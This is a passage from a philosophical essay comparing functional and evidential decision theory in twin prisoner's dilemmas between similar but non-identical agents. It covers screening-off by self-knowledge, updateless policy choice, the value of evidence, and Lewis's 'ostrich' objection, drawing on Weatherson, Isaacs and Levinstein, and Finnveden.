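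The distant agents in ECL raise a further difficulty because they have different values. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* observes that FDT sets the recommendation only for agents with exactly the same prior probabilities, graph and observations. In their treatment of the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares also give separate outputs to an agent that enjoys smoking and one that doesn't. On a strict reading, *s* is zero for every agent with different values, however many of them there are.

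The post considers several ways real agents might match after all. One is that both follow the ideal theory exactly on easy problems and only approximate it on hard ones. If the twin dilemma counts as easy, their functions for easy problems could be the same. The post objects that the agents would have to classify exactly the same problems as easy, since by its standard even one difference makes the functions different. That standard seems too strict. Two calculators that agree on all sums below a million can depend on the same addition function even if only one of them handles larger numbers. But the objection is stronger in practice, because agents seldom face problems easy enough for either to follow the ideal theory exactly.

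Alternatively, different agents might converge on an obvious way to approximate a theory. The post replies that this would help the conditional version more, because even imperfect convergence raises the correlation. An agent with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one.

The conditional version is not certain to cooperate either. An agent with too little computing power may fail to notice the correlation. Agents may also start from a few simple principles, rather than a simplified version of the ideal theory, and come to resemble that theory only as they grow more capable. They may then be too weakly correlated to cooperate, particularly if their developers chose different principles. The post concludes only that, other things being equal, the conditional version is preferable for anyone who wants robust cooperation with similar opponents. It denies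 that any neutral measure of performance could show either version to be correct.

### When knowledge of the ideal verdict screens off the other agent

According to the post, the conditional version cooperates if nothing screens off the correlation. In the post's own model, knowing the ideal recommendation would screen it off. If the approximations are independent given that recommendation, an agent that knows it learns nothing more about the other agent from its own act. Δ is then zero, and the conditional version defects even if the ideal theory recommends cooperating.

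The agent doesn't need to be certain what the ideal theory recommends in order to defect. Its belief about that recommendation plays the same role as the signal of its type did earlier. So if approximations are right 90% of the time, the agent defects once it is more than about 92% sure of the recommendation.

This threatens the conditional version most in simple and famous problems. An agent that has read a few pages about decision theory may already know that ideal agents cooperate with their exact twins. In a complicated negotiation, it may have little idea what the ideal theory recommends until it has tried to work it out, and its own conclusion is then useful evidence about what a similar agent will conclude. But the well-known result about twins concerns two ideal agents. An agent that faces another approximator needs to know what the ideal theory recommends for that problem, and may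 be much less sure of it.

Also, knowing the recommendation removes the evidence your choice gives about the other agent only if the two agents depart from it independently. If they share the reasoning that follows the recommendation, including the thought that they should now defect, Δ rises again. The same is true of any preliminary result.

The two versions therefore have opposite weaknesses. Any difference between the functions can make the causal version defect, but knowing the ideal recommendation doesn't affect its choice, because this version cuts the link to the ideal theory anyway. Small differences hardly affect the conditional version, but the screening-off argument applies to it in much the same way as to EDT.

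### Describing the function more coarsely

A functional decision theorist could answer that the post describes functions in too much detail. Two agents shouldn't be prevented from cooperating just because their rooms are different colours. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* outlines how an agent could reason about such a case. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout a valid record of the function's calculation gives another valid record, so the function must return the same act in either room. Translating a program doesn't change what it does, so this reply can also cover a twin that runs a translated version.

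This is a good answer when the agent can prove that a difference doesn't matter. Two methods of multiplication that always give the same result compute the same function, so FDT can treat them as one. But the post's approximations sometimes recommend different acts, so the agent can't prove that the differences between them don't matter.

One could go further and describe both agents as following "the method our teacher taught", with occasional deviations. The agent then sets the output of that method. If each agent follows it 90% of the time, each can expect 1.8 if the method recommends cooperation and 0.2 if it recommends defection. Under FDT the agent should therefore cooperate, whereas under the finer description it should defect. The agents, their payoffs and their correlation are the same, so the difference in advice comes only from the choice of description.

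A description can also be too coarse. A CDT agent and an FDT agent both "calculate the expected value of each act and choose the highest." If that meant they were running the same function, an FDT agent might cooperate with someone who was certain to defect. FDT therefore needs a rule for how much detail a description should include, and the rule can't just be to choose whichever description gives the most attractive result.

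A commenter on the 2022 post questions whether any such rule exists independently of the agent's purposes. The commenter describes these graphs as practical tools for predicting what happens when an agent decides, and suggests that agents with different concerns may reasonably draw them differently. This weakens the post's claim that the causal version must defect. But a graph that predicts well may include every useful correlation, including some that FDT was designed to ignore. If an agent keeps the arrow from its teacher because the arrow helps with prediction, the agent needs some other reason to cut the connection between a homeowner's payment and her termites.

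### Treating the other as a close approximation

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) give a version of FDT's reasoning that seems to cover similar agents directly. They write that if the agent's algorithm returned defection, the twin would defect too, because she runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm." The 2022 post objects that they don't explain why a close approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in their introduction that a full statement of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave for future work.

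The phrase could mean that the twin probably runs exactly the same algorithm. FDT then cooperates if *s* is above 1/3, but *s* is zero if the twin is known to run only a close approximation. The phrase could also mean that the twin runs the same algorithm with occasional errors, which FDT can handle easily, as the earlier calculation with a 30% error rate shows.

Neither reading covers two reliable algorithms that return the same act in 99 situations out of 100. Their record of agreement doesn't show what one would return if, impossibly, the other had returned something else in this situation. So it doesn't establish that if one had returned defection, the other would have done so with probability 0.99. For example, a program that checks whether a number is prime and a program that checks whether it is odd agree about most small numbers. But if the first had wrongly classified 7 as composite,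 we would have no reason to think the second would have called it even. Two agents with the same teacher may be more closely connected than these programs, but FDT would need the missing account of similarity to explain how.

### Imagining oneself as the ideal agent

The 2022 post also considers a more ingenious reply. An approximating agent doesn't know everything the ideal theory recommends, but it knows that the other agent's approximation depends on that theory. So it could decide as if it were setting the ideal theory's output. If the other agent follows the ideal theory 90% of the time, setting that output to cooperation has an expected value of 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7, compared with 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for defection. Two agents that both reason like this would apparently cooperate.

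The post expresses doubt that such an agent really affects the other, and if it doesn't, the reasoning is only a pretence. The doubt is reasonable. A student who gets a sum wrong doesn't change the right answer, and so doesn't change what other students write. Similarly, an approximating agent may defect when the ideal theory recommends cooperation, but this doesn't change that recommendation, which is what the other agent's act depends on.

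The post then argues that the pretence can fail even if we allow it. Suppose first that the other agent doesn't reason this way. The agent is then imagining an ideal player facing an ordinary approximator. These players are in different positions and so face different problems, and the ideal player's choice doesn't determine the approximator's.

If both agents use the trick, each imagines itself as an ideal player facing someone who only imagines being one. Each expects its opponent to believe that both players are ideal, and therefore to cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator yields 3 instead of 2, so each defects and both get 0.

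This last argument assumes that the imagined ideal player takes its opponent's cooperation as settled. A defender could reply that the ideal player would foresee that its opponent, making the same calculation, might defect for the same reason, which would make cooperation attractive again. But the two agents would then be cooperating because their calculations are alike, even though they run different approximations. To count this likeness as a reason, the causal version needs the account of similarity it was meant to avoid. In the conditional version, the likeness can count as evidence as long as neither agent's self-knowledge screens it off.

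## Choosing a policy before the self-knowledge arrives

An evidentialist can concede that an agent's self-knowledge screens off its act from a similar agent's and still advise it to cooperate. Under *updateless choice*, the agent follows the policy that had the highest expected value before certain information came in, whatever that information turned out to be. If that information includes the agent's considerations *K*, then from the earlier standpoint a decision to cooperate is still evidence about a similar agent.

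An agent in the two-type model that follows ordinary EDT defects once it learns that it is of the first type. An updateless agent with the same knowledge still uses the values calculated for an agent that doesn't know its type. If agents' types influence their choice of policy as strongly as they influence their acts, a policy of cooperating is worth 1.46 and a policy of defecting is worth 0.54. The updateless agent therefore cooperates, and it would do the same if it learned that it was of the second type.

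Whether to choose a policy before the self-knowledge arrives is a separate question from whether to use the causal or the conditional version of updateless theory. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* borrows a scheme from Scott Garrabrant that treats the two as independent choices. Agents that merely had the same teacher need the conditional version whether they choose before or after the self-knowledge arrives.

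### What an agent gains by choosing early

A game in Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) shows how choosing late can hurt an EDT agent. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin tries to guess how it landed. He has reliably predicted what the agent would say after heads and what the agent would say after tails.

If the coin lands heads, "Up" is better whatever the demon does. If it lands tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from "Down" and 34 from "Up", so it says "Down". But because its answer depends on the coin, the demon can tell how the coin landed, and the agent averages 42 over the two results. An agent that says "Up" whichever way the coin lands tells the demon nothing about it and averages 127, mostly because it wins 400 whenever the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails.

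An EDT agent that chose its policy before seeing the coin would say "Up" both times. Weatherson instead concludes that evidentialists can't defend their theory by pointing to its winnings, because some versions of CDT also say "Up" both times yet earn less than EDT in Newcomb's problem. He leaves open whether defenders of theories that assess whole policies can argue this way.

### Acting against what one knows

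The updateless agent has a higher average but does worse in some cases. When it sees tails, it accepts 34 instead of 44 for the sake of a prize it could have won only if the coin had landed heads. In the twin dilemma, an agent that knows *K* gives up 1 by cooperating and, on its present evidence, gets nothing in return. Critics object that a rational agent shouldn't ignore what it knows.

The agent ignores less than the objection implies. A policy can depend on information. For example, a sensible policy might be to cooperate unless the other agent turns out to be a machine that always defects. Information about the agent's own type is less useful. Suppose two agents are certain to choose the same policy and to carry it out. Each gets 2 from always cooperating, 0 from always defecting, and an average of 1 from cooperating only if they are of one particular type. The best policy therefore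 ignores their type, and unlike in Weatherson's game, it benefits them whichever type they turn out to be. Still, an agent that knows *K* can see that the other's choice no longer varies with its own, and it needs some reason to act as if it did.

It may also be unclear which earlier standpoint to use. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) summarise in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, an agent should do what, at the beginning of its life, it would have wanted to bind itself to do. But an agent may never have been able to compare policies without knowing *K*, particularly if Eells was right about how much of *K* any decision maker must know. One of the sisters who want approval could average over all the strengths her desire might have had, but she would then be choosing partly on behalf of desires she knows she doesn't have.

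### Knowing how one chooses policies

Moving to an earlier standpoint doesn't help if the agent also knows how it chooses policies. Let *J* stand for the beliefs, desires and rule it uses to choose a policy. If the agent knows *J*, and any causes it shares with the other agent affect its choice of policy only through *J*, the screening-off argument applies to that choice as it did to the act. Partial knowledge may be enough. If tendencies to choose policies follow the two-type model, an agent that is 93% sure of its own tendency already prefers to defect.

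The agent could choose from an even earlier standpoint, where it doesn't know *J* either. But it would make that choice by some further procedure, which it might also know. The regress stops only if the agent chooses from a standpoint where it doesn't know some of its own reasoning.

One possible standpoint for choosing a policy is that of an agent that knows *J* but hasn't worked out which policy *J* leads to. Its choice of policy would still be evidence about the similar agent, but so would a single act by an ordinary EDT agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do. Updateless choice adds something only when the agent has learned facts about itself, such as the strength of a desire, that would settle its act but not its choice of policy. It can't preserve the correlation if the agent has complete self-knowledge.

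### Whether an EDT agent should learn its type

An agent that doesn't choose updatelessly might try to stay ignorant instead. Suppose it can learn its type for free before meeting its counterpart, and that a counterpart who stays uninformed still cooperates at the model's rates of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that learns its type will defect. If its counterpart stays uninformed, the agent can expect 2.7 if they are of the first type and 0.3 if they are of the second, which averages 1.5. If the counterpart learns exactly when the agent does, both defect:

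| The agent's plan | The other stays uninformed whatever the agent does | The other learns exactly when the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay uninformed and cooperate** | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| **Learn its type and defect** | 1.5 | 0 |

At these rates, self-knowledge harms the agent only if its decision to learn is correlated with the other agent's. Even a slight correlation is enough. If the other is certain to stay uninformed when the agent does, a 3% chance that it learns when the agent learns makes staying uninformed better. The harm depends on the correlation rather than on how likely the other is to learn. If the other has a 50% chance of learning regardless of what the agent does, learning is worth 0.75 to the agent, while staying uninformed is worth at most 0.27.

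If each type behaves more consistently, an EDT agent avoids self-knowledge even when nobody else's learning depends on its own. Suppose uninformed agents of the first type always cooperate and those of the second type never do. Staying uninformed and cooperating is then worth 2, while learning and defecting is still worth 1.5. The agent switches from learning to staying uninformed when the two types' cooperation rates reach about 0.91 and 0.09.

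Not all knowledge about a correlation has this effect. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, proves that some evidence leaves an agent's expected influence on another unchanged. The reason is clear from the formula for Δ. Let *A* be cooperating, *A′* defecting, *B* the other's cooperating, and *e* any one of the results that an investigation might have:

Δ = Σ P(*B* | *A*, *e*) × P(*e* | *A*) − Σ P(*B* | *A′*, *e*) × P(*e* | *A′*)

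If the agent's act is no evidence about the result, then P(*e* | *A*) and P(*e* | *A′*) both equal P(*e*), and Δ is the average of the values it would have after each result. Investigating can then raise or lower Δ, but on average leaves it unchanged. An agent's act is evidence of its type, however, so the condition fails when the result is the agent's type, and Δ can fall to zero whichever type it turns out to be.

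An EDT agent therefore has reason to find out how similar the other agent is, even when it has reason not to find out its own inclination. In one of Finnveden's examples, each of two agents can pay $1 to send the other $3, and each can press a button that reveals whether Δ is 0.5 or 0.1. If the two values are equally likely, Δ is 0.3 on average, which is too low for either agent to pay. Pressing the button and paying only if Δ is 0.5 has an expected value of $0.25, before subtracting the cost of pressing, if the other agent's plan depends on the same result. Finnveden concludes that agents in symmetric cases like this always seek such evidence if it costs little enough.

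### The ostrich

Lewis objected that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news and so "commends the ostrich as rational". An agent that would rather not know its own type seems to fit that description of the ostrich. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the objection but think that Newcomb's problem, the case Lewis used, doesn't establish it. FDT and cohesive decision theory also recommend taking only the opaque box there, and neither recommends it because it would be good news.

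Their own case concerns John, whose captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees a red light, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain that he responds to every red light the same way. He now sees a red light.

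If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, both lights may be red, in which case the second adds no evidence and the chance of tails is 0.9. Or the first may have been green and the second red, in which case they cancel out and the chance is 0.5. Since he can't tell which round this is, paying lowers his estimate below 0.9, so he should pay according to EDT. Yet those who pay face torture exactly as often as those who don't. Their estimate is lower only because they see more red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of tails.

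On one disputed view about this kind of evidence, John learns only that he sees red at least once, so his estimate is about 0.84 whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. No two rounds then look alike, so it no longer matters whether the disputed view is right, and paying lowers his estimate from 0.9 to about 0.867.

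Isaacs and Levinstein say that the tickle defence can't help, because John's actual choice matters, not any inclination he feels beforehand. This is right if his responses in the two rounds are certain to match, because the John of one round is then an exact twin of the John of the other. But they also say that the case works without certainty, and their argument is less secure there. If John already knows how he usually responds to red lights, and his departures from habit in one round are independent of those in the other, paying now gives him almost no evidence about the other round, so he should keep his dollar.

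If John chooses updatelessly, he also won't pay, even without this self-knowledge. Before the first light, his chance of torture is 0.5 whether or not he plans to pay, and planning to pay costs him about $1.09 on average. An evidentialist who chooses policies from that standpoint can therefore cooperate with a similar agent and still not pay in John's cell.

Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's reply that "ostrich-like" has several senses, some of which fit every standard decision theory and some of which don't fit even EDT. He would reserve the term for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, perhaps with a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. But John pays a dollar for nothing except better news, and Ahmed's reply doesn't address that.

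CDT agents may refuse free evidence too. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, discusses a bet that pays 1 if a hidden coin is heads up and loses 2 if it isn't, so it is worth taking only if heads is more than 2/3 likely. The player may first look in another box. A psychologist has placed the hidden coin heads up if he predicted that she would look, and he is right 60% of the time. Suppose that what she sees in the other box could favour heads by 3 to 2. If it did, she would put heads at 0.69, because having looked is also evidence, and she would bet. But when she decides whether to look, CDT requires her to disregard what looking would indicate about the prediction. She therefore calculates that, even with the 3 to 2 evidence, heads would be only 0.6 likely and the bet would lose 0.2 on average, so she may refuse to look in order to stop herself from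 betting. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz shows that, under plausible assumptions, a causal theory that forbids non-ratifiable acts never forbids free learning. That doesn't help an evidentialist who wants to cooperate, because an agent following such a theory always defects in the twin dilemma.

An agent that avoids learning its type because its counterpart would then learn too is not just managing the news. At the model's rates, two uninformed agents average 1 each, and two informed agents get nothing. The agent is much more like John if its learning makes no difference to what the other learns. With perfectly consistent types, it should give up as much as 0.5 under EDT to stay uninformed, even though informed agents average 1.5 against uninformed counterparts and uninformed agents average only 1.

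### Commitments made in advance

Sometimes an agent avoids information because it can't commit to a later choice. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent that knew the contents would take both boxes whatever they were, and the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So the agent pays to avoid learning the contents, which it wouldn't need to do if it could commit to taking one box. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's case, because paying prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as a mistake.

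Similarly, an agent that had bound itself to cooperate could learn its type without changing its choice. A binding commitment also avoids the main objection to updateless choice, since the agent never has to decide against its present evidence. But the agent must commit before it knows *K*, and its decision to commit must be evidence about the other agent.

Finnveden uses an example to show why this last condition matters. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can appoint a successor that always defects or one that chooses updatelessly. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will appoint an updateless successor, which would almost certainly act the same way as hers. Her updateless successor would therefore expect to gain $4 by cooperating. But Alice doesn't regard her choice of successor as evidence about Bob's choice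 or about what his successor will do. She expects $5 from Bob's side whichever successor she appoints, so she appoints the defector to save $1.

So EDT doesn't in general recommend becoming updateless. According to Finnveden, an EDT agent wants its successor to benefit those the agent itself was correlated with when it made the choice, not those the successor is correlated with later. An agent that sees no correlation when it can commit will not bind itself for the sake of one that might appear afterwards.

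A CDT agent may also want to commit early, but its reason is what the commitment would cause. If it committed to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor examined it, the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. If it were about to be copied, it would commit to cooperating, because the copy would inherit the commitment. Two agents who had the same teacher years ago don't have this reason to commit, because neither one's commitment can now affect the other.
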